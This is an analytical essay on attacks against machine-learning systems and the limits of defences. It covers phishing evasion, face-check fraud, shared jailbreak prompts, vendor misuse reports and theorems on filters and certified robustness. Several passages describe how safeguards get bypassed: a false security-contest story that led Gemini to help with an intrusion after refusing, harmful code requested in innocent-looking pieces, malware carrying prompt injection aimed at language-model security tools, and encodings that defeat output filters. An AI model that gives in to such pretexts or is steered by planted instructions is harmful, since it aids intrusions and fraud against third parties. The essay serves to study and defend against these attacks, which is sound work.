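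A phishing page has to convince the victim as well as evade the detector. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues found that most phishing pages altered to evade a detector fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing pages. People noticed added spelling mistakes more readily than a replaced background, although replacing the background changes the picture much more. A limit on the number or size of pixel changes would therefore exclude the less noticeable alteration first.

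### Why attackers rarely have a gradient to follow

In most laboratory tests, the attacker faces a single classifier and sees its output. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a different arrangement at Facebook, where someone who wants to post a forbidden picture has to get past four layers of checks. The first checks for signs of automated posting, and the second for fake or stolen accounts. The third compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users. Only the last layer, which researchers usually attack, evaluates the content.

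The first layer is meant to stop the rapid, repeated queries that a black-box search needs. A blocked attacker doesn't learn which layer blocked them, and the same image may get different responses on different days. Estimating a gradient under these conditions would be slow, and the attacker would probably lose several accounts.

Query counts can also give the wrong idea of how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, competitors altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth team 9,982, so by the usual research measure the winners' attack was about thirty times as efficient. But the winners were two specialists who rewrote the pages using detailed knowledge of web design, and they finished on the last of the 42 days. The fourth team automated its queries,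 which probably took little human work. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so their finishing date overstates their effort, but a criminal with little time might still prefer the fourth team's method.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns programs that detect network intruders, likewise states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients. It describes changes made with no knowledge of the detector as the more practical threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks a malware detector with the gradient search that Zou and colleagues designed for suffixes, but also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. That attacker needs more trials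 but no gradients, and can find the same weak points. The lack of evidence for gradient attacks in real use is therefore only limited reassurance.

### Masks, wigs and other people's photographs

The largest count of attacks comes from face checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies people's identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The attackers wanted to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently during the pandemic. They wore masks, used deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos), or presented pictures and videos of someone else. In a later case, US prosecutors accused a New Jersey man of using wigs to get fake driving licences verified through ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

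NIST's taxonomy classifies these as evasion, but they have little in common with a perturbation. If a fraudster holds up a photograph of Anna and the face matcher identifies it as Anna, the match is correct. The system's mistake is accepting a picture as a live person, and a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes would make the same mistake. ID.me needed a better test of whether a live person was present.

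The figure of 80,000 covers only the attempts that ID.me noticed. If it noticed 99% of all attempts, about 800 others got through, and if it noticed 80%, about 20,000 did.

Vassilev and colleagues also list successful attacks on commercial malware detectors and an email filter. These were demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to attacks in the wild. They show that the products were vulnerable, but unlike the ID.me cases, they don't show that people had a motive to attack.

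### Does anyone need an invisible change?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A number plate that only confuses software may not help a driver avoid a speed camera, because a person may review the photograph. Covering the plate in mud makes more sense. A subtle attack would often be better in both cases, but the attacker doesn't need one.

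Gilmer and colleagues then tested how well robustness to small changes protects a classifier from an attacker who ignores the size limit. They used Mądry and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its size limit. When they changed only the background, leaving each digit fully readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. An even simpler attack, drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle, took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

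In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on such pictures. Mądry and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 error rates of 4.8% without adversarial training and 12.7% with it. If the crockery shop's classifier had these error rates and each outcome were independent, a customer who sent five unaltered photographs of a broken jug would have a 22% chance of at least one mistake from the ordinary classifier and a 49% chance from the adversarially trained one.

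Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. Let *p* be the share of inputs that come from attackers who use small perturbations. The two classifiers make equally many errors when

p × (accuracy gained under attack) = (1 − p) × (accuracy lost otherwise).

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7.9 percentage points. It raised accuracy on attacked pictures by at most 45.8 points, assuming the ordinary classifier would have got all of them wrong. On that assumption, the gains and losses balance when the share of pictures that are attacked, p, is 7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison for another defence in which the break-even share was 7.1%. Attacks could easily exceed those shares in spam, but are unlikely to in refund claims for crockery. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which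 they seldom are.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, agree that a small fixed limit does not match real threats. They defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This follows if a real attacker can make every change in the small set and others besides, since the model's worst result over the larger set cannot be better than its worst result over the smaller one. *RobustBench* (2020) accordingly calls this kind of robustness "necessary but not sufficient". But the argument doesn't account for what attackers know. A classifier can fail against researchers who have its gradients and still work for years against phishers who don't, especially behind checks like Facebook's.

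Carlini and colleagues have a second reason that doesn't depend on criminals. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst input might find it. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to write both papers, disagreed with Gilmer and the other co-authors on one point. He argued that, for security, how often a model makes errors on ordinary inputs matters less than whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against several models. Small perturbations do well on all three counts. They are a reasonable way to look for weaknesses in a classifier, but a poor guide to which attack the shop should expect first.

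### Jailbreak prompts that people share

Enthusiasts made the first public record of jailbreaks. From early 2023 until 2024, the website JailbreakChat collected prompts that people could combine with their own forbidden requests. Visitors voted on which prompts worked, and the site listed the most popular first, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes. Researchers soon used the site as a source. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT, took 78 prompts from it.

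*Do Anything Now* (2023) gathered a broader sample of 15,140 prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Platform users had identified 1,405 of them, or 9.3%, as jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that wrote and shared prompts, 803 had posted at least one jailbreak. Jailbreaking was a hobby for hundreds of people rather than the work of a few experts, and the prompts were in ordinary language that anyone could copy.

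The 9.3% is a share of what people chose to publish on sites that partly existed for jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how often users try to jailbreak a chatbot. Votes are imperfect evidence too, because a prompt may keep the votes it earned before the developer trained the model to refuse it. Someone who depends on a jailbreak to commit crimes also has good reason not to post it, because companies can read these sites too.

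### What companies report about misuse

AI companies can see what criminals and government-backed hackers type into their systems. In January 2025 Google reported only a "handful" of attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards with publicly known jailbreak prompts, according to Computer Weekly. In one case, a group pasted in a public prompt and added a simple programming request. Gemini wrote one harmless piece of code but refused to write the next. Fortune (2025) reports that hackers tried such jailbreaks less often than they used Gemini for research, for example on potential targets.

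The attackers soon had more success with a plausible story. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini declined, but when the hacker claimed to be competing in a security contest, it gave information that would help with a real break-in. The hacker then opened many requests with the same claim. An Iranian group posed as students working on a university project or paper. It once asked for help with a program that still contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server, which helped Google disrupt the group's operation.

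The supposed contestant's new wording was clearly a jailbreak, though it had no code, strange suffix or elaborate role-play. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. A filter that reads only the conversation can't check whether the user is one, so the company has to look at the account behind it.

Other attackers avoid making a forbidden request. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and the hackers it banned mostly asked for things that looked innocent. One Russian-speaking operator requested separate pieces of code that could each have a legitimate use, then probably assembled them elsewhere. A judge that scored the replies one at a time, as most jailbreak experiments do, might count no successes even if the finished program worked. OpenAI therefore looks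 for patterns in an account's behaviour over time. The same approach would help the crockery shop catch a customer who collects the discount code letter by letter.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these hackers abilities they could not have got from public sources. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI also says it cannot verify what the hackers did outside its platform, where they would have combined the models' outputs.

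In 2026 both companies described attackers who use AI models as one tool among several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine models with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Because an attacker whom one model refuses can try the next, the weakest model on the market matters more than the average one. FAR.AI's comparison showed that some models are far easier to jailbreak than others.

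By February, Google (2026) had seen no direct attacks on the most advanced models by sophisticated state-type hacking groups, but private companies often tried to copy its models by collecting their answers. Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Both findings can be true because a group can use a model heavily without attacking it.

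### Do optimised attacks get too much attention?

*How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 workshop talk, argues that jailbreaks differ from attacks on image classifiers because people can easily write them by hand. The talk accepts that advanced optimisation is useful for studying the worst case, but objects that it takes up too much of the literature and that little thought is given to whether the jailbreaks it finds matter for safety. Researchers have mostly ignored attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, which the talk calls very prevalent. It also regards many published success rates as artefacts, because newer models often respond safely without a stern refusal and some tests don't recognise those responses as safe.

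The misuse reports support the complaint about conversations. The hacker in Google's report succeeded on the second attempt by responding to a refusal, and the operators in OpenAI's report returned to the same code across several chats. No one in the published cases used a computed suffix. For classifiers, Apruzzese and colleagues documented the imbalance in 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Experiments used images in 63% of the papers and malware, phishing or network intrusion in only 5%. In 20%, the experiments included a real system. The talk's summary gives no such count for jailbreaks, so "disproportionate" is a judgment in their case.

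That judgment was also more accurate in 2025 than it is now. In 2026 Xu and colleagues tested attacks spread over several turns, and Franco's tree search reworded requests in response to the target's replies, much as the hacker did. Such programs also optimise, but they produce sentences a person might write.

Resistance to gradient-based suffixes is weak evidence that a model will resist other jailbreaks. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, a persuasive template succeeded almost every time against the Llama models that best resisted such suffixes. The suffixes could still serve as a minimum test, which is how Carlini and colleagues defend small perturbations, but a developer who can afford only one test would learn more by hiring someone to argue with the model.

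### Coded words and disguised programs

Laboratory studies of encoding often use Base64 and ciphers, because the intended reader is a language model that can decode them. On social platforms the readers are people, often strangers, who have to understand a post at a glance, so the codes are simpler. TikTok users write "unalive" for "kill", for example. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators about such "algospeak". Many used it in posts that they thought the platform had no good reason to restrict, for instance by writing "le$bean" for "lesbian". They chose spellings that their audience could still find. A filter that learned all these codes would block more of what its owner wants blocked, but it would also enforce any unfair restrictions more thoroughly.

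Harmful communities also use these codes. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 by people who promoted eating disorders. When Instagram restricted certain hashtags, users switched to altered spellings, which grew more complicated over time. Posts under the altered tags drew more participation and contained more material about self-harm. The restrictions may not have caused this, because the most committed members may have been the first to adopt the new tags. The study does show that a list of banned words soon goes out of date. Normalisation would undo some of the altered spellings, but a table of characters can't match a coined word such as "unalive" to the word it replaces.

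Unlike a private cipher, a code for strangers has to be well enough known for newcomers to understand it, so the platform's moderators can learn it too. As with spam, new spellings appear as the filter starts to catch the old ones.

Film pirates can use much heavier disguises. Gilmer and colleagues cite people who hid films inside 360-degree videos to get them past YouTube's copyright filter. Malware only has to run on a computer, so its code doesn't need to be readable to a person. In 2025 Google found an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software looking for known patterns would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. But its makers had disabled part of the rewriting function, and Google judged that it could not yet break into anything. Another program, FRUITSHELL, was already in use and contained instructions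 intended to mislead security tools built on language models, which is a form of prompt injection aimed at a filter. The use of this technique in real malware shows that someone thought it worth trying, but not that it works.

Attackers may also leave the content unencoded and change where they put it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes criminals who placed deceptive instructions on the public sharing pages of Gemini and ChatGPT, because security filters trust those addresses.

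Some attackers disguise text to avoid making human readers suspicious. OpenAI reports that one group of scammers asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, or removed them afterwards, apparently because people had begun to see them as a sign of AI writing. This could fool an employee who reads refund claims and trusts their own sense of what a machine would write, but it wouldn't affect the shop's word search.

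### Attacks that leave no public record

In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such attacks are more common than these counts suggest. In a single month, one phishing detector had faced at least 100 likely attempts, none of which would normally have become a public incident. A successful evasion looks normal to its victim. For example, if the crockery shop's classifier accepts an altered photograph, the shop records a valid refund.

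Company reports also miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because a company such as OpenAI can examine only the conversations on its own service. These people have less need of jailbreaks, since anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals. The published jailbreaks therefore come disproportionately from people who had a reason to use a company's model and did not hide well enough to avoid a ban.

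Companies also choose which cases to describe. In the roughly 20 months to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. That figure counts only the investigations it finished and published, so it doesn't measure how much misuse occurred. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) consists largely of case studies of scams and influence campaigns, which help readers learn attackers' methods but can't be used to calculate rates of misuse. A company has an interest in showing that it catches offenders and that its models refuse them, and it may withhold a method that still works so that others don't copy it.

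OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This estimate can undercount scammers, because a scammer asking for a polite translation has a reason to hide the purpose, while someone checking a suspicious message does not. If OpenAI recognised everyone checking for scams but only one scammer in three, the two uses would be equally common.

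## What can be proved about stopping each attack

A better attacker may succeed even after a red team has found nothing or a year has passed without incidents. A mathematical proof can rule this out, but only for systems and attacks that fit its assumptions. Researchers have proved that perturbations below a certain size cannot change a particular classifier's answer. For jailbreaks and encodings, the main theorems instead show that some kinds of defence must fail against at least one input.

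### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one whose labels provably withstand changes to the input up to a certain size. The program makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to every pixel value and has the ordinary classifier label each copy. It then returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how large a change the returned label is certain to withstand.

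Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change with a total size below R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The total size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values, where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

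Suppose the crockery shop uses σ = 0.5, and the classifier calls 90% of the noisy copies of a broken jug "damaged" and 10% "intact". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A customer whose changes stay below that size can't get the answer "intact" by any method, even with full knowledge of the classifier.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues found the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that call 90% of the noisy copies "damaged". It separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size d lowers its probability of "damaged" to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. At d = 0.64 this is Φ(0), or 50%, and "damaged" loses its majority. No other classifier in this group can be fooled by a smaller change, so the guarantee holds whatever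 the network's size or internal workings.

The shop can only estimate the probabilities. If the model labels 900 of 1,000 copies "damaged", the shop can be 95% confident that p_A is at least about 0.88, which lowers R to about 0.6. Testing more copies gives a tighter estimate but takes more computing.

### How much a radius of 0.64 covers

A perturbation with a total size of 0.64 can change one value by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, it changes each by less than half a level. The usual experimental limit of 8 levels per value allows a total size of about 12.2, which is about 19 times as large.

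More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct labels on unchanged pictures | Pictures with a correct label and a guarantee at this radius | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
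| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

Guessing among a thousand categories would score 0.1%, so these results are substantial, but experiments suggest that much better results are possible. The best ImageNet model on RobustBench keeps 62% accuracy under attacks that change each value by up to 4 levels, which can have a total size of about 6. No known attack lowers that figure, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

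The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than the radius R. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any such change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer, so the probabilities alone can't show whether the shop's classifier would withstand it. Putting stickers on the stop sign or photographing the jug from another angle changes the image by far more than any radius in the table. The guarantee also covers only whether an answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. If the smoothed classifier calls an unaltered picture of a broken jug "intact", it is guaranteed to repeat that mistake for any change within the radius.

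### Formal verification

Unlike smoothing, which adds noise to get a guarantee, formal verification examines the network itself and tries to prove that no permitted change to the input alters its label. Exact methods give a definite answer by checking, in effect, every combination of the network's units being on or off. Fifty units already allow about 10^15 combinations. Good solvers skip most of them, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks larger than about 100,000 units, and those networks needed special training that limited what they could learn.

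Conservative methods reduce computation by calculating ranges. If each pixel may vary by 8 levels, the program works out a range that is sure to contain every possible value in the first layer, then in the next, and so on to the final scores. If the score for "damaged" must lie between 3 and 9 and the score for "intact" between −2 and 2, no allowed change can switch the label. If the ranges overlap, the program can't certify the picture, even though there may be no successful attack, because the ranges can include combinations of values that never occur together.

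Robey extends verification to the kinds of variation that pictures undergo in the real world. Some networks contain smooth S-shaped functions, which are hard to handle exactly, so the verifier encloses each curve between straight lines and tightens the lines where they are too loose. This allows proofs to cover more realistic changes, but someone must first describe those changes mathematically, and a dishonest customer can make changes that don't fit the description.

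### Is a loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Adversarial training and smoothing both reduce accuracy on unchanged pictures. Some researchers have proposed that such a trade-off is unavoidable, and a toy example shows how it could be.

In a hypothetical set of photographs of damaged and intact goods, each photograph has one bold feature, whether a crack is visible, which gives the correct label 90% of the time and which no small change can alter. Each also has 100 faint features, which average 0.2 above a midpoint for damaged goods and 0.2 below it for intact goods, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the faint features gives the correct label 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each faint feature by 0.4 towards the wrong label makes those of damaged goods look exactly like those of intact goods, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. A classifier that relies on the crack alone is 90% accurate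 with or without the attack.

In this toy world, no classifier can be both nearly perfect on ordinary pictures and accurate under attack. If it misclassifies a share e of ordinary pictures, it can be right on at most a share 9e of attacked ones, so an ordinary error rate of 2% means at most 18% accuracy under attack. To score above 90% on ordinary pictures, a classifier has to rely on the faint features, which the attacker controls.

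Real photographs need not work like the toy example. A person can recognise a broken jug before and after a tiny change, so at least one way of classifying pictures is both accurate and robust. In Robey's experiments on CIFAR-10, giving robustness more weight in training made two networks of different sizes more robust but less accurate on unchanged pictures. However, a new training method improved on earlier ones in both respects. So at least part of the current loss in accuracy comes from the available methods, and the toy example can't show how much would remain with a perfect method.

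### Can a long enough prompt always bring out a behaviour?

No comparable guarantee exists for jailbreaks, because the wording of a request isn't confined to a fixed radius. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt will bring it out.

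They treat a language model as a mixture of two simpler ones:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

P₊ behaves well, P₋ behaves badly, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone types anything. In the shop, P₊ might be a discreet clerk and P₋ an indiscreet one. Each sentence in a prompt shifts the weights towards whichever clerk was more likely to produce it. If an indiscreet sentence carries at least β units of evidence on average, it multiplies the odds in favour of the indiscreet clerk by about e^β. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

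(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋, where ε is the remaining difference on a scale from −1 to 1.

With β = 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. If α is one in a billion, five sentences raise the odds to about 72 to 1 in favour of the indiscreet clerk. The formula gives 4.9 sentences for ε = 0.1. If training made the behaviour another million times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than three extra sentences.

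Some common precautions make the required prompt longer without removing the problem. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. If the operator samples 100 answers and shows only the best behaved one, the attacker has to add less than one sentence to the prompt in this example. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the discreet clerk, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

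### Do the assumptions describe current systems?

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Llama 2. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. Their estimates implied that about three sentences would change the original's behaviour, which matched the result. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. But the copy was only a substitute for the bad part that the theory assumes, which nobody can extract from a real model. The tests also concerned disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, not dangerous instructions.

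The assumption that α is above zero is easy to accept, since language models normally give some probability to almost any text. It is much less obvious that a real model contains a part that behaves badly whatever text comes before, and that every further sentence makes this part more likely by a similar factor. Users also write appalling things to well-behaved assistants. If training has taught a model to separate the user's words from its own, the user's words may be little evidence about how it should behave. Llama 2 evidently did not separate them well enough. Nobody has published estimates of α and β for the leading models of 2026.

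The theorem also covers a model on its own, with fixed weights. A current system may have a filter or probe that blocks the resulting answer, and Wolf and colleagues suggest methods that control a model's internal values while it runs. A model that reasons about its safety policy before answering adds well-behaved text of its own. The conversation result suggests that the attacker would then have to write more, but the researchers did not test this.

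Finally, "bad behaviour" in the theorem means a badly scored next sentence. One such sentence would be enough to reveal the shop's discount code, but not to give an attacker ten correct steps, because a prompt can't bring out knowledge that the model lacks. The theorem is a good reason not to treat rare behaviour as impossible, but it doesn't predict how many sentences or hours an attack on a current system would take.

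### Filters that see only the answer

The obstacle with encodings is that the same content can take so many forms. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examined filters that try to judge what a text means rather than check it for listed strings.

Suppose the assistant and a customer share a private code in which "blue jug" stands for MAPLE. A filter that sees only the reply "blue jug" has no information about the code. If it must block everything that the customer could turn back into a forbidden text, it has to block "blue jug" and every other reply, because any reply could stand for a forbidden text in some code. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that such a filter must allow everything or nothing.

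The argument assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, but real models make mistakes when they try. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that a model that writes one token after another can't produce properly encrypted text unless it has a large private memory or outside tools. However, many current models have tools that run programs, and an attacker often needs only a simple code.

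The assumption that the filter reads only the answer matters more. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the request. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both, so it can detect an instruction to use a code.

When a request contains a program, a filter might have to decide whether that program would ever print something forbidden. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but predicting what an unfamiliar program will do is also hard in practice.

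Restricting the permitted answers gives limited protection, because even an assistant that may only say "yes" or "no" can reveal a secret over enough separate conversations, as in a guessing game. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary security measures, such as monitoring users and controlling what each part of a system can access. Access controls help whatever encoding an attacker uses, because the assistant cannot reveal information it was never given.

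### Filters with less computing power than the model

Most operators want a filter that uses much less computation than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. Roughly, the harmful request is hidden so that recovering it takes a calculation that the model has time to finish and the filter does not.

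The theorem guarantees that such a model exists, but not that any commercial model is one. Ball and colleagues designed theirs for the proof and call its behaviour contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, for example, thieves stole over $60 million through what had seemed a purely theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. One case doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody keeps a list of contrived weaknesses that stayed harmless. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It reports that the difference in computing power is a weakness in deployed systems with unmodified models.

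An attack that gets past the prompt filter may still fail if an output filter recognises the answer as harmful. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail too, even when they have more computing power than the model. Their proof applies to harm that is hard to recognise, such as their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Harm is easy to recognise in the shop's plainly written code, but it may be harder to recognise in a long scientific answer.

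A filter can also rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Rewriting could destroy a hidden message, but it fails if the message can survive every edit the filter may make. The proof of this uses methods for watermarking text, which have to leave a mark that survives editing.

Ball and colleagues conclude that no system of outside filters can make a model safe, and that good judgment has to be part of the model. Their proofs cover filters without access to the model's internal activations. Anthropic's probe reads those activations after the model has at least partly interpreted the request, so the proofs don't show that the probe must fail or that it will succeed.

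### The cryptographic assumptions after autumn 2026

The results of Ball and colleagues depend on several cryptographic assumptions, unlike those of Wolf and colleagues and of Glukhov and colleagues. Such assumptions hold that certain problems are hard to solve, and AI systems have recently overturned some long-held beliefs about which problems are hard.

One assumption is that one-way functions exist. These are easy to calculate, but no efficient program can reverse them. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. As Quanta Magazine explains, nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and secure cryptography would be impossible without one-way functions. Another assumption is that public-key encryption exists, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a secret key can read.

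The result about fast filters also needs time-lock puzzles, which take little time to make but a fixed, larger amount of time to solve. Solving the classic version requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes, though anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut. A newer version relies instead on learning with errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

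In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in OpenAI's new running time as

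2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

This still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so it doesn't provide an efficient way to reverse one-way functions. It is even compatible with the stronger assumption that breaking a code takes time 2^(n^0.9). An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would mean that P equals NP and that one-way functions don't exist. Whether P equals NP remains open, as Fortnow confirmed in December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

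The practical effect is even smaller. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

New algorithms also refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths conjectures. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) explains that these were about whether problems known to be solvable in n² and n³ time could be solved somewhat faster. Those problems were already easy by cryptographic standards, and Ball and colleagues don't rely on either conjecture.

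The cryptographic findings announced in December could matter more. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies did not name the algorithms. If the weaknesses make it easy to find the two primes, a filter could use the shortcut too, and the classic time-lock puzzle would no longer support the theorem. The companies said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, some of which rest on close relatives of learning with errors. The lattice version of the puzzle therefore looks safer, although it could fail even if the standards hold.

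| What Ball and colleagues prove impossible | Assumption | Effect of the 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable prompt filter much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Unclear for the classic version; none known for the lattice version |
| A reliable efficient prompt filter when the model and attacker share a secret | One-way functions exist | None known |
| A reliable efficient prompt filter when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | Some schemes may be weaker, but the assumption needs only one that works |
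| A reliable efficient output filter when harm is hard to recognise | Time-lock puzzles exist | Unclear for the classic version; none known for the lattice version |

Breaking one candidate doesn't refute the general assumption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use or showed that all such schemes must fail. If an AI system ever showed that, the theorems of Ball and colleagues would no longer have a basis, and neither would most of the internet's security.

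### Worst-case proofs and the cost of an attack

A proof that every filter of some kind has a weakness doesn't show how many people can find it. Antivirus software has the same theoretical problem, since no program can identify every malicious program without error, yet it stops a great deal of malware. Trials can measure how much effort it takes to find a weakness. In Anthropic's bounty, the one serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

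*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the results of a trial can differ from a proof. The researchers tested a filter that searched a model's replies for known secrets. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The filter only checks for a short list of strings, so an attacker can't persuade it to let a secret through. But an exact search would miss a secret spelled M-A-P-L-E, so the result of Glukhov and colleagues still applies. If the researchers also counted leaks by exact search, they could not have noticed a disguised one. The trial is good evidence that persuading the model is not enough to get a secret past the filter, but weaker evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who also encodes the secret.

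Even an imperfect filter can make other defences work better. Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others. An attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the operator closes an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker has about a 5% chance of success per account and needs about 20 accounts on average. A skilled attacker would need fewer, because they learn from each failure. Still, opening accounts takes time and money and may attract attention, and none of these theorems includes those obstacles.
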